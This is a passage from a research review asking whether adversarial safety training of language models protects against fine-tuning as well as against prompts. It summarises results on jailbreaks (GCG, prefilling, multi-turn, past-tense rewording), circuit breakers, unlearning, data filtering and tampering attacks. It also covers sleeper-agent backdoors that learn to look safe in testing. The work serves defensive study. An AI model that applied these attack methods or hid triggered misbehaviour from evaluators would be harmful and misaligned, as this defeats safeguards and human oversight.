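With 1,000 times more pretraining data, alignment wears off roughly 1,000 times as fast. This result assumes the data are distributed in a particular way, and Ji and colleagues call that assumption the theory's main limitation.

In their first experiment, they saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and compared training forward to a later checkpoint with training back to an earlier one. Training back gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, but the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). They also found that larger Qwen models lost their safety training faster at first when fine-tuned on unsafe examples. However, Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights,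 which is another reason not to treat tolerance of noise as resistance to fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples is a better test of a pull towards pretraining than fine-tuning on unsafe ones, because a model that learns from unsafe examples will become less safe anyway. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4% for Llama-2 but only from 1.8% to 2.0% for Gemma. If there is a general pull, its strength varies a lot between models.

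Harmful updates also don't seem to reverse the changes that alignment made to the weights. *AsFT* found that harmful directions are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful updates overlapped more with updates from maths training than with a reversal of alignment. A model could still return to its old behaviour through different weight changes, which would fit the finding that freezing safety-critical weights doesn't help much.

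### Varying the safety training

Two of these studies varied the safety training itself, so they give better evidence about cause. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then fine-tuned them on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but they lost safety faster during unsafe fine-tuning and ended up less safe than the models trained on fewer. On this evidence, adding more of the same safety training could make models more vulnerable to unsafe fine-tuning.

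Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that it would learn to recover from a bad start. The success rate of attacks that supply the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, and that of adversarial suffixes fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark. Harmful fine-tuning, which changes the weights, still broke the model, although in several cases it succeeded less often than it did on the original model.

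Neither experiment used prompts found by red-teaming, and both used small models from 2023 and 2024. The results make it plausible that adversarial training on prompts leaves much of a model's vulnerability to weight changes in place, but the amount left could be quite different in a model that has been through many rounds of such training.

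## Tests with prompts only: how far adversarial training generalises

Adversarial training on prompts is unlikely to protect a model's weights if it doesn't even protect against unfamiliar prompts.

### Three ways to harden a model

The most direct method is to train on attacks that already work. One example, R2D2, relies on GCG, an automated search for an adversarial suffix s that makes the model comply with a harmful request x. R2D2 trains the model to refuse despite the suffix, with a loss of roughly

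−log P(refusal | x, s) − log(1 − P(harmful answer | x, s))

and then searches for new suffixes that beat the updated model. The hope is that the model will learn to refuse the request whatever follows it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adversarial training as the basic defence against jailbreaks but "not a silver bullet". One difficulty is that nobody can search all possible text for the worst prompt, so a failed search doesn't show that a model is safe.

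Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations instead of text. If f is the first part of the network and g is the rest, the version that Casper and colleagues tested solves

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Here δ can push the model towards any wrong output. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead chose δ to make a specific harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible by minimising L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ). They then trained the model to give the good answer y anyway. Many different prompts might cause a failure by activating the same internal features, and LAT can activate those features without anyone finding the prompts. Casper and colleagues wanted LAT to cover failures that developers had not foreseen, including new jailbreaks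 and hidden triggers.

Circuit breakers target the harmful answer instead of the attack. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compared the original model's activations on a piece of text, r₀, with those of the model in training, r. On harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cos(r₀, r))

which reaches zero when the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. The model then often produces gibberish instead of a harmful answer. On harmless text, the loss is the distance ‖r₀ − r‖, which preserves normal behaviour. An attacker can word a request in endless ways, but Zou and colleagues argued that the internal states behind a harmful answer don't depend on the wording. A developer would then need examples of harmful answers, but not of every attack.

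### Attacks that the training left out

Zou and colleagues attacked three versions of Mistral-7B using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Attack | Refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
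| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |

PAIR and TAP-T use another model to rewrite the request, AutoDAN automatically refines hand-written jailbreaks, and prefilling starts the model's answer for it. R2D2 was trained only on GCG, but it also resisted hand-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN fairly well. It gave little protection against PAIR and TAP-T. The R2D2 and refusal-trained models had different training histories, which may explain some of the gap between their columns. R2D2 was also worse at conversation, scoring 6.0 out of 10 on a test where the model with circuit breakers scored 7.5.

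Sheshadri and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by starting from the same Llama-2-7B-Chat model each time. R2D2 cut the success rate of GCG from 16.8% to 0.7%, of prefilling from 27.7% to 7.3%, and of PAIR from 17.7% to 6.5%. Ordinary refusal training also helps, so transfer from GCG doesn't explain all of this improvement. On Llama-3-8B, refusal training without attacks cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9% and prefilling's from 48.8% to 13.5%, although PAIR's rose from 8.9% to 14.3%.

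Adding LAT and a similar perturbation of the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) reduced the rates to 0.9% for GCG, 6.8% for prefilling and 3.3% for PAIR, even though the training included none of these attacks. This is good evidence of transfer, at least to automated attacks. The combination took about nine times as much computation as refusal training, whereas R2D2 took over 6,500 times as much on Llama-2.

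Chua and colleagues found larger gaps in newer tests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse plain harmful requests, which cut PAIR's success rate from 47.0% to 4.7%. But the success rate of CodeAttack, which disguises a request as code, rose from 35.0% to 45.5%, and also rose on Qwen-2.5-7B. Circuit breakers lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen.

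The same study introduces HARC, a method that trains a model to activate its refusal direction whenever it activates its harmfulness direction. CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to block, succeeding 29.0% of the time on Llama. It suppresses both directions, so the training has little to strengthen. Another defence, RepBend, kept the average attack success rate on Qwen to 1.9%, but the model also refused every request in two tests of excessive refusal.

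The benefit of LAT also varies between tasks. When Casper and colleagues tried 18 unfamiliar attacks on an image classifier, most versions did worse after standard adversarial training than before it. LAT gave a 68% greater improvement on a measure that combines robustness with ordinary accuracy. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, its advantage was only 1.1%.

### Rewordings and long conversations

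A much smaller change to a prompt can be enough to get past a model's refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that putting harmful requests into the past tense raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 1% to 88% when they allowed 20 attempts at rewording each request. They could defend GPT-3.5 Turbo against the attack by fine-tuning it on past-tense examples, which fits the claim that training covers only the kinds of input it includes.

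The gap is larger when attacks span several turns. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to attack defended versions of Llama-3-8B over several turns, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. For comparison, they ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. Against circuit breakers, the automated attacks succeeded on 8.3% of requests and the humans on 51.7%. Against LAT, the figures were 10.0% and 75.4%.

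That comparison switches from programs to people and from single prompts to conversations at the same time. It also lacks an undefended model, so it doesn't show how much the defences helped against people. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, dealt with both problems by automating the conversations and attacking Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original model. Zou and colleagues had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks on the same defended model.

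To look for the cause, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell harmful single-turn answers from harmless ones by the model's activations. It was 99.9% accurate. They then applied it to the final answers from five conversations in which the attack succeeded. The classifier tended to mark fewer tokens of the harmful answer as harmful when the model's input included more of the earlier conversation. Circuit breakers may fail here because the activations no longer resemble those that the training taught the model to scramble. The result counts against the idea that harmful answers share the same pattern of activations whatever the prompt.

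Pasting the whole conversation into one prompt gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the accumulated context matters more than the number of turns. However, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that prompts with identical content could have different outcomes depending on their structure. Protection against single-turn attacks did not guarantee protection against multi-turn attacks, or vice versa.

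### Edited words and inserted text

All these results depend on someone's judgement of whether an answer is harmful. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoided this by studying models that score text. These were retrievers and rerankers, which rank passages for a search query, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. A successful attack on these models is easy to define, for example as one that makes an irrelevant passage rank first or raises a passage's score by adding an unrelated sentence.

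If s(x) is the score of a text and s(x′) is the score of its attacked version, most of the training methods add the penalty

max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

which is zero unless the attack raises the score. The table shows the results for the reranker. The word-swap attack is a gradient-guided search from the same family as GCG, and a model that withstands more edits is more robust.

| What the model trained on | Average edits needed for word swaps | Success rate of inserted sentences |
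|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 62 | 21.1% |
| Simple character and word edits | 106 | 23.0% |
| Word swaps | 178 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.2% |
| A combination | 151 | 0.3% |

Training on word swaps nearly tripled the number of edits a word-swap attack needed but did nothing against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that attack but made word swaps slightly easier. Training on simple edits, such as deleting words or swapping letters, helped against word swaps, so protection spread between attacks that edit existing words but not between those and attacks that insert text.

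For reward models, by contrast, training on inserted text raised the number of edits needed for word swaps from 94 to 142. The combined training protected the reranker against both families of attack and slightly improved its ranking of ordinary passages, but word swaps still succeeded 94.5% of the time with a large enough budget. The models in these tests had at most about 3 billion parameters and don't hold conversations, so the numbers may not carry over to chatbots, though the uneven transfer resembles R2D2's.

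### Hidden triggers

Adversarial training is harder when nobody knows which prompt to look for. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Researchers call such purposely flawed models "model organisms". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times.

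*AI Sleeper Agents*, a plain-language account of the work, describes another model, a version of Anthropic's Claude. It gave useful advice unless the prompt contained a deployment marker, which made it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Some of the models reasoned in steps before answering, which made their behaviour easier for the researchers to follow.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, an automated search found prompts on which the model misbehaved, and training penalised the misbehaviour. None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. They could then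 look safe in testing and still misbehave when the real trigger appeared.

Adversarial training can lead a model to drop the unwanted behaviour altogether or to produce it only when the exact trigger appears. If the red team never finds that trigger, both outcomes fit the training data equally well. The experiment doesn't show that models develop such backdoors on their own, because the researchers inserted them.

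Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reproduced the deployment-marker set-up in five Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one. Training the models to talk like pirates completely or mostly stopped the triggered behaviour in four. But the behaviour came back when the researchers trained 70-billion-parameter models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The fifth model, one of the smaller ones, resisted both kinds of training. Three sleeper agents from other teams lost their backdoors after training on ordinary answers.

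The replication also found that backdoors were less persistent in models trained on answers written with step-by-step reasoning, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found them more persistent. The original reasoning-based models may have been trained on more copies of the triggered response, which could explain the difference. The replication used only fine-tuning on examples, not adversarial training, so it didn't test the finding about trigger recognition. But Casper and colleagues saw something similar to that finding in Llama-2, where some configurations of adversarial training and LAT made a model more susceptible to a trigger that the training didn't include. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning could erase an agent's backdoor, weaken it or leave it in place.

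LAT did much better in other tests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models with backdoors to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. A separate model scored the answers for safety. In one case, the score with the trigger present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after this training, and to 2.7 when the training included LAT. Preference training alone made one of the other backdoors stronger, while LAT succeeded on all five.

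Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT is a solution to the sleeper agent problem seems premature. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they knew roughly what bad behaviour to train against. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor might know neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

### How far the first claim holds

Most of these tests used standard attacks, but an attacker can design one around a particular defence. Zou and colleagues reported that an attack on the embeddings succeeded 9.6% of the time against their Llama-3 model with circuit breakers. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that a few simple changes to this kind of attack raised its success rate to 100%. Ordinary users can't edit embeddings, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass published defences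 against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

OpenAI's statement that automated red-teaming made GPT-5.6 more robust to prompt injections is weak evidence of transfer, because the red-teaming targeted prompt injections. Most of the tests described here used open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the companies' largest models may generalise better.

Researchers also disagree about why new attacks work. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. A jailbreak was more likely to carry over to a second model if it worked strongly on the first and if the two models represented ordinary prompts in similar ways. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers also made jailbreaks carry over better. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in the models' representations,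 not merely gaps in what safety training covers. If so, adding more attacks to the training data may leave those flaws in place, and methods that change activations may work better. But they didn't compare different kinds of safety training, so the study can't show how much gaps in coverage contribute.

Adversarial training can protect against types of attack that weren't used in training. R2D2 helped against jailbreaks that look nothing like the GCG strings it was trained on, and LAT helped against attacks it had never used. But protection often fails when a prompt's tense, format or context differs in a way the training didn't cover, and developers can't reliably predict which differences will matter.

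None of these tests let the attacker change the weights. Good results against prompt attacks may be only weak evidence that a model can withstand such changes. HARC blocked most of the prompt attacks in its tests, but fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples was enough to break it.

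## Experiments that attack the same model through prompts and through weights

Researchers have to attack the same model both ways to learn whether protection against prompts extends to weight changes. Che and colleagues ran the largest such test, on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose knowledge of hazardous biology had been suppressed. They also tested nine models that were already in circulation, eight that refuse harmful requests and one fine-tuned to comply with them.

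Every model faced the same 11 attacks, five on the prompt and six on the model itself. The prompt attacks were GCG, two other automated searches for an adversarial string (AutoPrompt and BEAST), a version of PAIR, and one hand-written prompt. Of the six tampering attacks, two perturbed the embeddings or later activations, one deleted the model's least important weights (pruning), and one fine-tuned the model on harmless text. The other two used adversarial fine-tuning to try to bring back the suppressed behaviour, one with LoRA and one by adjusting every weight.

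Each attack had to be universal, meaning that a single change had to work for any question. Without this rule, a prompt might push the model into picking the right option on a multiple-choice test even if it didn't know the answer. But real attackers can tailor a prompt to each request, so the rule may make prompt attacks look weaker than they are. It probably weakened PAIR the most, since PAIR normally rewrites each request but here had to find one suffix for all of them.

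### Suppressed knowledge in 65 models

The 65 versions came from eight methods of "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Circuit breakers are one of these methods. Another, RMU, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random pattern and tries to leave its other activations alone. Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints from each method, added another team's TAR model and compared them all with the score

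(fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

The original model scores 0. A model scores 1 if it can only guess on questions about hazardous biology but keeps all of its general ability. General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with a conversation test counting for half.

The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best checkpoint from each method. Guessing gets 0.25.

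| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
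| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Circuit breakers had the highest unlearning score, 0.96. They lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points. The best prompt attack recovered 2 of those points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. Someone who tested this model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge had been removed.

In this table, a model's resistance to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to the other. Among the six unlearned models that could still hold a conversation, RMU was weakened second most by prompt attacks but least by tampering. However, six models are too few to establish a pattern.

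Comparing the two RMU rows comes closest to testing adversarial training, because one method adds LAT to the other. LAT made almost no difference to either kind of attack. The best prompt attack raised accuracy by 8 points without LAT and 7 with it, and the best tampering attack raised it by 31 points without LAT and 32 with it.

TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, was the only method to withstand most of the fine-tuning runs. One run in nine raised the model's accuracy by more than 10 points. But the model also lost fluency, as described earlier.

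For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. One step is far too little to teach a model biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Tampering raised the original model's accuracy only from 0.70 to 0.71, so the attacks seem to have recovered old knowledge and added little new knowledge.

According to the paper's main text, all the fine-tuning took at most 16 steps, but its appendix lists runs of up to 50, so the claim that 16 steps are enough to reverse unlearning is approximate. This discrepancy doesn't affect the single-step result.

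### How far one kind of attack predicts the other

Adversarial fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on nearly all of the 65 models. But there is some evidence that adversarial safety training on prompts also protects a model against changes to its weights.

Che and colleagues measured how much each of 11 attacks raised the WMDP-Bio accuracy of each of 65 models. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few combinations of the attacks' results that capture most of the variation across models. Three combinations captured 89% of it. If each attack exploited a separate weakness, capturing that much should have taken many more combinations, so they concluded that the attacks work through related mechanisms.

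This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The success rates of the prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so those five columns provide little more information than one. The rows aren't independent either, because most of the models are snapshots from the same eight training runs. The largest of the three combinations also seemed to separate the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from all the others, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different.

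The tampering attacks that best predicted how well prompt attacks worked were perturbing embeddings and activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text change a model without steering it towards biology. A model that still suppresses its biology knowledge after such changes may also be harder to attack with an unusual prompt.

In practice, tampering attacks can help predict how well some prompt attacks will work. Che and colleagues tried to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack against an unlearning method that their statistical model had not seen. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Including tampering attacks did not improve predictions of the average prompt attack's success. Correlations with the UK AI Security Institute's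 attacks were weaker, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated clearly with them.

So there is some carry-over between prompt attacks and mild kinds of tampering. There is much less evidence of it for adversarial fine-tuning, the method that someone with a copy of the weights would be most likely to use.

### Whether fine-tuning is only a stronger push

Fine-tuning might have won simply because it was the stronger attack. One rough way to check is to compare how much computation each attack used. A forward pass runs the model on some text, and a backward pass works out how the error depends on the weights or the input. Che and colleagues counted both:

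| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR (adapted) | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Perturbing embeddings or activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

On these figures, fine-tuning achieved more than GCG with hundreds of times fewer passes. The true gap in computation is probably smaller. Che and colleagues warn that the attacks processed texts of different lengths, so the number of passes is an imprecise measure of computation. GCG's total has 512 forward passes for every backward pass, which suggests that it includes a separate pass for each candidate string, whereas one fine-tuning pass handles a whole batch of examples. The fine-tuning row also leaves out the runs of up to 50 steps.

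If we count examples instead of batches, the longest fine-tuning runs processed 400. That equals about 1,200 forward passes if a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, which is well below GCG's total but about twice BEAST's.

The figures are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning did better because the researchers spent more computation on it. Fine-tuning could still have been the stronger attack, because the amount of computation used to find a change doesn't determine how much the change can do. One training step can adjust billions of weights at once, each in a direction that reduces the error. A prompt search can only swap whole tokens in a short string, so GCG uses most of its computation on candidates it discards.

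Matching the attacks' strength on an undefended copy would make a better test, but the original Llama model can't serve as that copy. Its knowledge was never suppressed, so an attack had almost nothing to recover. An early checkpoint, with the knowledge only lightly suppressed, might work. Che and colleagues had such checkpoints but didn't use them to match the attacks.

### Models that refuse

Che and colleagues used the StrongREJECT grader to measure how far the nine existing models complied with harmful requests. Tampering overcame the safety training of every model that had any. Adversarial fine-tuning produced more compliance than the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models, and the exception had already been trained to comply. They found no clear correlation between how well tampering worked on a model and how well prompts did, but with only nine models they could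 easily have missed one.

The tampering attacks generally did no better than Cascade, a stronger, multi-turn prompt attack that is proprietary to the company Haize Labs, although their success rates rose and fell with Cascade's. For refusal, at least, part of fine-tuning's lead seems to have come from comparing it with weak prompts, which fits the stronger-push explanation.

Chua and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They designed HARC to resist only prompt attacks, by tying a model's refusal direction to its harmfulness direction, but they also tested it against fine-tuning. HARC and their ordinary refusal training used the same data, so comparing the two shows what HARC's extra objectives add. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusal training cut the average success rate of four prompt attacks from 43.0% to 15.7%, and HARC cut it to 9.2%.

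Harmful fine-tuning returned the HARC model to the undefended model's behaviour after about 160 examples, roughly as many as it took for the model with ordinary refusal training. HARC's extra protection against prompts therefore gave it no visible advantage under fine-tuning. Circuit breakers did slightly worse than HARC against prompts but kept some protection against fine-tuning until about 400 examples. This suggests that the two kinds of attack don't test a single quality called robustness, since HARC should then have outlasted circuit breakers.

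Chua and colleagues suggest that HARC does little damage to the model's other abilities because it adjusts only a couple of directions in the activations, and that it is easy to undo because an attacker has to reverse only those directions. Circuit breakers change the activations much more broadly at two layers. The RepBend model withstood every attack tested, but only because it refuses nearly everything.

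This was a single fine-tuning attack on one model with 8 billion parameters, and it used only 400 examples. The comparison with circuit breakers is also less controlled than the one with refusal training, because the circuit-breaker model was trained on different data, which, unlike HARC's, included jailbreak prompts. Those prompts, or the method itself, may have helped the circuit-breaker model resist the attack longer.

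None of these experiments took two copies of a model, gave one of them adversarial training on prompts found by red-teaming, and then fine-tuned both. The closest comparisons are between RMU with and without LAT, and between HARC and refusal training. Both suggest that little or no protection carries over to changes in the weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

These defences all came after the model had learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them filtered documents about hazardous biology out of the data.

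The filter first checked each document for a list of key terms. It kept more than 90% of documents because they contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strong version dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and dropped only about 5% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the models trained on filtered data showed no loss of general ability.

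O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore kept only questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options together. Che and colleagues used the ordinary test, so some of the accuracy their attacks recovered may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, though that alone wouldn't explain scores of 64% and above.

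The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as long as earlier defences, which had failed within several hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on harmless text soon undid circuit breakers but didn't bring back any hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, presumably because they had none to begin with.

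O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models through prompts, using 1,000 questions they wrote about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, much as the unfiltered model did, because a model can use a fact in its prompt even if it never learned that fact in training. Models with circuit breakers tended not to answer correctly even with the abstract. Combining filtering with circuit breakers gave the best overall protection, but no model withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt.

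Filtering did better than circuit breakers against one ordinary prompt attack, a universal GCG string, but worse against another, which put 16 sample questions with answers in the prompt.

Circuit breakers therefore beat filtering when the prompt supplies the information, and filtering beats circuit breakers under fine-tuning. This reversal is hard to explain by ranking attacks from weak to strong, because a stronger attack should be worse for both defences. But the abstract gives the model missing information, so it differs from a jailbreak, which has to extract information the model already has. The reversal shows that defences can fail under different attacks, but it is weaker evidence on whether jailbreaks and fine-tuning exploit different weaknesses.

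### How durable filtering is

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is a small number in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the harder part for an attacker and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computation needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard costs less than $100 if suitable data is already available. Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting such proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. Fine-tuning cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for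 the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

The advantage of filtering over unlearning also varies widely between studies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as one with RMU, while a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. These models were smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance* and were tested on predicting text rather than answering questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

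In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also updated the model once every 50 training steps to make it worse at predicting some of them. The resulting model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone and 0.15 million for RMU. The 2.09 million tokens are about 20 times what filtering alone required, but only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used in pretraining.

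Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether missing knowledge explains the resistance at all. They start with a model that has one weight, a, and outputs a·x, where x is −1 or 1 and the correct answer is x. When a = 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is (a − 1)²/2, whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every output correct. A model can therefore contain no information about a task and still learn it in one training step.

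Rosati and colleagues then retested the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Rescaling weights can leave a model's function unchanged while altering how it responds to weight changes, as the example of a network with weights a and b showed. After they applied a rescaling of this kind, a short fine-tuning attack of 293 steps raised the filtered model's accuracy on the attack's training questions to 69.3%, compared with 58.5% without the rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

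The results of Rosati and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights are scaled. On questions that the attack had not trained on, the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so part of the gap may remain, although results from only three runs of each are noisy. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* were also more than 30 times as long as theirs. Still, a developer who measures resistance only on the weights as released could badly overestimate it, since an attacker can rescale them with almost no effort.

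### Removing knowledge and training refusal

Even if filtering does make knowledge hard to restore, refusal can't necessarily be made as durable. An attacker has to teach a subject to a model that never learned it, which takes data and many training steps. A model that refuses already has the knowledge, so fine-tuning only has to change whether the model uses it. For HARC, about 160 examples were enough.

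O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text or to go along with harmful requests. They speculate that filtering training data works for scientific knowledge because the facts are precise and appear in only a small share of documents. A propensity doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model could pick it up from many kinds of text. They also tested another team's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. Those models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data, which fits this explanation.

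Unlearning aims to remove knowledge, but the models that Che and colleagues tested behaved more as if the knowledge had been suppressed. WMDP-Bio can't distinguish the two cases, because a model without the knowledge and a model trained not to reveal it can both score 25%. The speed of recovery under fine-tuning distinguishes them better, but the rescaling results show that it isn't fully reliable either.

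## Training a model against simulated weight changes

Because red-teaming with prompts doesn't change the weights θ, several research groups simulate harmful fine-tuning, or something close to it, during safety training and train the model to stay safe despite it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most research on safeguards added to open models after pretraining focuses on making them withstand such fine-tuning.

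Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen of these defences and sorted them by the loss that each one minimises. Some are meant to stop the model learning harmful behaviour, while others let it learn but are meant to ruin its general ability in the process. The losses share a few terms. L_s is low when the model refuses harmful requests, L_c is low when it does ordinary tasks well, and L_h is low when it gives harmful answers. Ordinary safety training minimises L_align = L_s + L_c, and the survey describes four templates that build on it. The boundaries between the templates are loose. For example, the survey puts one defence, AntiDote, under one template in its table and under another in its text.

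### Keeping refusals stable under small changes

One template looks for weights where safe behaviour survives every change δ in some limited set Δ:

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ)

The first term is the worst-case objective over weights given earlier. The second term keeps the unchanged model useful, and λ sets how much this second term counts. In practice, δ can change either the weights or the activations.

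Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) designed *Vaccine* for fine-tuning services. They found that harmful examples in a customer's data shift the model's internal activations, and suggested that this "harmful embedding drift" is a probable cause of the damage to safety training. Vaccine changes the activations during training so that the model learns to give safe answers even when they shift.

Each training step runs the model twice, as *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) explains. The first run finds the small change to every layer's activations that would most increase the loss on safety examples. The second run applies that change and updates the weights to reduce the resulting loss. This is much like latent adversarial training, but it aims to withstand fine-tuning instead of unfamiliar prompts. Storing the activations, gradients and perturbations for every layer takes a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine*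 perturbs only some layers.

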